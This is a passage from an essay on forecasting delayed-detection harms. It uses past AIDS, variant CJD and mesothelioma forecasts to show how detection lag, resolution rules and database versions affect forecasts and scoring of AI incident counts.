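Official US forecasts from the same period turned out too high. According to the National Academies' *Confronting AIDS*, the Public Health Service estimated in 1986 that 1 million to 1.5 million Americans had the virus, and expected more than 270,000 AIDS cases by the end of 1991. It based the case forecast on the trend in reported cases, not on back-calculation. By the end of 1991, health departments had reported just over 200,000 cases. Some of that year's cases had not yet been reported, so the forecast was less wrong than it first appeared. The estimate of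 infections was probably also too high. In 1990, CDC, the US public health agency, estimated that about 750,000 people had the virus at the start of 1986.

### Variant CJD

Variant CJD is a fatal brain disease that people caught mainly by eating beef from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. British investigators recognised it in 1996, when nobody knew how long it took to develop. The first few cases could have been a large part of a small epidemic with a short incubation period, or the start of a huge one with a long incubation period.

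In 1997, Cousens and colleagues published a forecast in *Nature* for variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease that ranged from fewer than 100 cases to tens of thousands. Three years later, Ghani and colleagues still could not rule out more than 100,000. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives the actual UK total as 178. Cases peaked in 2000, and the last known UK patient died in 2016.

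Forecasts stayed high even after cases had peaked. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* (Garske and Ghani, 2010) predicted a later peak of about 11 cases a year, with a 95% range from 1 to 65. Its median forecast for all future cases was 390, with a range from 84 to 3,000. In a test of their own model, Roberts and colleagues count only six cases from 2011 to 2023. The 2010 forecast covered a longer period, but Roberts and colleagues now expect an average of 2.7 more cases, with a 48% chance of none.

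The high end of the 2010 range depended on the assumption that many people carried the infection without symptoms and could pass it on. Surveys of stored appendixes gave some evidence for carriers, finding abnormal prion protein, a possible sign of infection, in about 1 in 2,000 to 4,000 samples. But researchers also found it in samples from before anyone had documented BSE, so the surveys may have counted something that rarely leads to illness. A forecaster who counts flawed AI systems and assumes that each will eventually hurt someone could make the same mistake.

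Another forecast for the same disease was too low. When Roberts and colleagues fitted their model only to cases up to 2006, it predicted 6.8 later cases, but 18 occurred. If 6.8 had been the right average, the chance of 18 or more would have been well below one in a thousand. Yet the full data hardly changed the estimated incubation period, raising its mean from 11.8 to 12.1 years and its standard deviation from 3.0 to 3.4. Late in an epidemic, almost all the remaining cases come from the tail of the delay distribution, so a small error there can more than double the forecast.

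For the remaining cases, the main uncertainty concerns people with genotypes that have produced only one confirmed case so far. Roberts and colleagues tried many combinations of incubation period and susceptibility for this group, then weighted each one by its likelihood, meaning how probable it made the cases seen so far:

- expected future cases = Σ (future cases in each scenario × its likelihood) ÷ Σ likelihoods

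An AI forecaster can also weight each scenario's forecast by the probability of the existing record under that scenario. Suppose the forecaster expects 40 more harms under one scenario and 10 more under another, and the existing record has a probability of 2% under the first and 8% under the second. The weighted forecast is (40 × 2 + 10 × 8) ÷ (2 + 8) = 16 more harms. This calculation assumes the forecaster considered the two scenarios equally likely before looking at the record.

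Even with weighting, the forecast depended on the tail of the delay curve. It rose from 2.7 to 6.6 cases when the curve had a heavier tail. If doctors had missed four past cases, the forecast was 4.9 with the original curve and 17.9 with the heavier-tailed one.

The researchers could partly test their worst case of 65 future cases straight away, because it implied five or six cases between 2024 and 2026. Surveillance had found none by September 2025. Pessimistic forecasts about AI would be more useful if they also included a prediction people could check soon. However, the value of such a check depends on how thoroughly people look for cases. Pathologists used to examine the brains of 70% to 80% of suspected CJD patients after death and now examine fewer than 10%, so a year without cases is weaker evidence than it once was.

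### Deaths from asbestos

Mesothelioma, a cancer almost always caused by asbestos, rarely appears within 15 years of first exposure and often takes more than 60. In 1995, Peto and colleagues forecast that mesothelioma deaths among British men would peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year around 2020. They based this on deaths from 1968 to 1991 and assumed that a man's risk depended separately on his age and his year of birth.

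Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues explain in *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* (2005) that this model failed because death rates in the 1990s rose more slowly with age than it implied. They replaced it with a model based on people's exposure to asbestos over the century, and forecast that deaths among men and women together would peak at 1,950 to 2,450 a year between 2011 and 2015. For men alone, the best estimate was 1,857, almost a third below the bottom of the 1995 range.

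The new model came closer but was slightly too low. *Projection of mesothelioma mortality in Britain using Bayesian methods* (Tan, Warren and colleagues, 2010) reports more than 1,700 male deaths in 2006, already close to the predicted peak. Britain's Health and Safety Executive later recorded roughly 2,500 deaths a year among men and women for much of the 2010s.

Two versions of Hodgson and colleagues' model fitted past deaths equally well. In one, the lungs slowly clear asbestos, and in the other they don't. Among men under 90, one version predicted a peak of 1,983 deaths in 2011 and the other 1,846 in 2013. The researchers preferred the version with the later peak, partly because it agreed better with records of asbestos imports. Likewise, if two models of AI harm fit the incident record equally well, data on the use of AI systems may help a forecaster choose between them.

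The long delay also made part of the forecast easier. Asbestos exposure after 1980 hardly affected the predicted peak, because most people who would die around 2013 had been exposed before 1980. The total up to 2050 was much less certain, because it depended on exposure whose effects had not yet appeared in deaths up to 2001. Similarly, a forecaster can estimate next year's discoveries of a slow AI harm largely from past use, but needs assumptions about new systems to forecast much further ahead.

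### How wide a range should be

How wide a forecast's range had to be to reflect the real uncertainty depended mostly on how well forecasters knew the delay. For variant CJD in 1997, the top of the range was hundreds of times the bottom because the incubation period was unknown. For mesothelioma in 1995, the delay was known and the top was only 22% above the bottom. That range was still wrong because the model was wrong about exposure, which knowing the delay couldn't correct.

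Forecasters who learn about detection lag may also predict too much harm if they assume that correcting for it always raises the forecast. The 1986 AIDS forecast, the high forecasts for variant CJD and the 1995 mesothelioma forecast were all too high. A large backlog of undetected harm is a hypothesis that needs evidence, such as a known delay or an audit.

A forecaster who assumes too short a delay between an AI harm and its detection may predict too little harm. Assuming a ten-year delay without evidence could justify almost any number of hidden victims.

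### Existing questions about AI incidents

In Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), the drug company Roche asked how many AI incidents and hazards in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology would occur from February to May 2026. There were 59 in the same months of 2024 and 103 in those of 2025. At one point, the site's forecasters gave a 72.5% chance that the total would be from 105 to 134.

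The question gives a clear source and the filter to use on the OECD's chart. The answer is whatever the chart shows once data for May are available, and the question has no rule for later revisions. If the chart shows 134 that day and 136 a month later, the later figure would give a different answer. The word "occur" is also misleading, because the OECD's monitor can count an old harm as an April event if it first makes the news in April.

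The site Manifold lets people bet play money on future events. One of its questions, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, covers incidents in 2026 that cause more than $100 million in damage and are "publicly documented by December 31, 2026". A trader asked whether an incident that happened before the question opened would count if it came to light later, and the creator replied that any incident in 2026 counts. The written deadline still excludes a 2026 incident that becomes public in 2027.

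This deadline should lower the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of one such incident during the year, equally likely on any day, and that the delay before disclosure is exponential with an average of one year. If the incident happens, the chance that it becomes public by 31 December is 37%, so the chance of both is 30% × 37%, or 11%. Losses of $100 million may become public faster than that, but a forecaster should estimate how much faster before betting.

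Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* counts events from 2025, including those before the question opened, if a problem with the AI system or misuse of it directly caused them. One commenter objected to the phrase "directly and unambiguously". People may notice a harm quickly but take years to agree on its cause, so a strict standard of proof lengthens the effective detection lag.

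Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage but excludes cumulative damage from several incidents. The exclusion makes the question easier to settle, but it also leaves out systems that cause many small harms, which can go unnoticed for years. A low forecast on this question is therefore weak evidence that harms that build up slowly will be small.

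### Fixing the terms in advance

The forecaster should write down the terms of the forecast before seeing the result. This hypothetical forecast covers a year in which 400 harms are expected to begin, with detection delays that are probably exponentially distributed and average one year.

| Term | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Harm and unit | Chatbots give dangerous medical advice that injures someone; one incident per injured person |
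| Date that counts | Onset from 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Source and version | The last dated copy of a named database on or before each resolution day |
| Resolution days | 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2029 |
| Harms that begin | 400, whether or not anyone records them |
| Delay distribution, F | Exponential; mean of one year, tested from six months to two years |
| Ever-recorded share, π | 1 in the main forecast, tested down to 0.5 |
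| Recorded harms at the end of 2027 | 147 in the main forecast, 43 to 227 in the tests |
| Recorded harms at the end of 2029 | 366 in the main forecast, 142 to 397 in the tests |
| Late reports | Added to the year of onset and counted only on the second resolution day |

The ranges for recorded harms reflect only uncertainty about F and π, so the real ranges should be wider. The number of new harms is also uncertain. A forecaster who derives that number from a base rate should use effective exposure.

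Harms and recorded harms need separate forecasts because the two forecasts have different uses. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a chatbot needs a forecast of all harms, recorded or not. A forecast of recorded harms is easier to check, like FIRST's forecast of the number of published software flaws.

The choice of source can change the incident count by a factor of ten. Stanford HAI reports 362 incidents in 2025 from the AI Incident Database, but a six-month average of 326 a month from the OECD's monitor, equivalent to about 3,900 a year.

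The result of a forecast can also depend on which version of the database is used to check it. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives 123 incidents for 2023, based on the AI Incident Database. The background to Manifold's loss-of-control question gives a later count of 149. If someone had asked in 2023 whether the database would list more than 130 incidents for that year, the answer would have changed from no to yes between the two counts.

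The incident count for a given year can keep rising long after the year ends. In its roundup for February 2024, the AI Incident Database (2024) included a fatal Tesla crash from May 2022 and a November 2022 case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a false discount. Both belong in the 2022 count, although the roundup covered a month more than a year after 2022 ended.

One way to avoid the problem is to wait. According to The Decoder's *Incidents of AI misuse are rapidly increasing* (2023), the 2023 AI Index stopped its incident count at 2021 because the 2022 entries still needed checking. Another is to use a dated copy, such as Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which is labelled 20 April 2026. A question that names this version has a fixed answer, even though the database keeps changing.

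The rule for late reports also has to cover revised dates, split entries and deleted duplicates. The simplest rule is to use the database as it stands on the resolution day. If the question depends on a count corrected for delay, the forecaster must choose the correction method and its settings in advance. Otherwise, they will be tempted to choose the correction that makes the forecast look best.

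Saving a copy is worthwhile even if the database's maintainers promise to keep old versions. For a chart like the OECD's, the forecaster should save the numbers, the filters and the date. The AI Incident Database has a page on reporting lag, the time from each incident to its first published report. A forecaster can save this page as evidence for F, but this lag doesn't include the wait between publication and entry into the database.

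A later resolution day gives a more complete count of harms but a longer wait. If the mean delay is one year, then two years after the year ends, the database holds 91% of that year's harms that will ever be recorded. If the mean is two years, reaching 90% takes about four. Few people can wait that long for a forecast to prove useful, so it works well to set an early resolution day for harms recorded during the year and a later one for harms that began during the year.

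### Scoring the same forecast twice

Suppose a forecaster predicts that 400 harms will begin in 2027, and exactly 400 do. Suppose also that all of them eventually enter the database, after a mean delay of one year. Another forecaster, who ignored the delay, predicted 150.

| Count taken | Harms from 2027 on record | Forecast of 400 minus record | Forecast of 150 minus record |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 147 | +253 | +3 |
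| End of 2028 | 307 | +93 | −157 |
| End of 2029 | 366 | +34 | −216 |
| End of 2032 | 398 | +2 | −248 |

At the end of 2027, the rival's forecast looks almost perfect, and the accurate forecaster seems to have overestimated the harm almost threefold. Two years later, the accurate forecaster's prediction of 400 is within 10% of the count. An organisation that rewards forecasters at the end of each year would therefore favour people who predict the early record, even if they are badly wrong about the harm.

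The score of a probability forecast also depends on when it is checked. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* notes that answering 50% to everything gives a score of 0.25. Suppose the first forecaster gave a 70% chance that more than 300 harms would begin in 2027. According to the record at the end of 2027, the answer is no and the score is 0.7² = 0.49. According to the record at the end of 2028, the answer is yes and the score is 0.3² = 0.09.

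Only the later answer should count towards this forecaster's accuracy, because the question was about harms, not the early record. Such a question can resolve to yes as soon as the count passes 300, but it can't resolve to no until late reports have come in. If an organisation scores each question as soon as it can, its early results will contain too many yes answers, and forecasters who tend to predict a lot of harm will look more accurate than they are.

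Scoring again also tests the assumed delay. If 147 harms are on record at the end of 2027, several delay distributions could explain them:

| Mean delay | Harms that began in 2027 | On record at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 259 | 257 |
| 1 year | 400 | 366 |
| 2 years | 690 | 490 |

A count near 490 at the end of 2029 would suggest that delays were longer than the forecaster assumed, unless people had started searching harder for old cases. The later count can't test π, though, so someone still has to look for harms missing from the database.

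### Judging someone else's forecast

Surfshark's *2023 was a record year for AI incidents* (2024) shows how easily people can misread a recent count. The company, which sells privacy software, copied data from the AI Incident Database on 16 January 2024. It reported 54, 33, 14 and 22 incidents for the four quarters of 2023 and wrote that companies appeared to be starting to prevent incidents. (The quarters add up to 123, although the page gives 121 for the year.)

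The later total of 149 contains 26 more incidents. Even if all 26 belong to the second half of the year, that half would have 62 incidents, compared with 87 in the first. Incidents added by the time of the later count therefore explain at most about half of the original gap. The rest might reflect fewer harms, less press attention or incidents added even later, so the figures don't show that companies had improved.

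A reader can ask the following questions about a forecast of AI harm:

1. Does the number refer to harms or to recorded harms?
2. Does each case count in the year it began, the year it made the news or the year it entered the database?
3. On what day did the forecaster copy the data, and how complete were the latest months by then?
4. Where does the delay distribution come from? If it comes only from recent cases that people have already found, it is probably too short.
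5. How much does the forecast change with a longer delay, a heavier tail or a lower π?
6. Did use of the systems, search effort or reporting rules change during the period behind the trend?
7. If the forecast assumes a large backlog, what evidence supports it, and what should people see within a year if it exists?
8. Did the forecaster test the method on old copies of the data and compare it with a simple alternative?
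9. Which source, on which day, could prove the forecast wrong, and will anyone score it again after late reports arrive?
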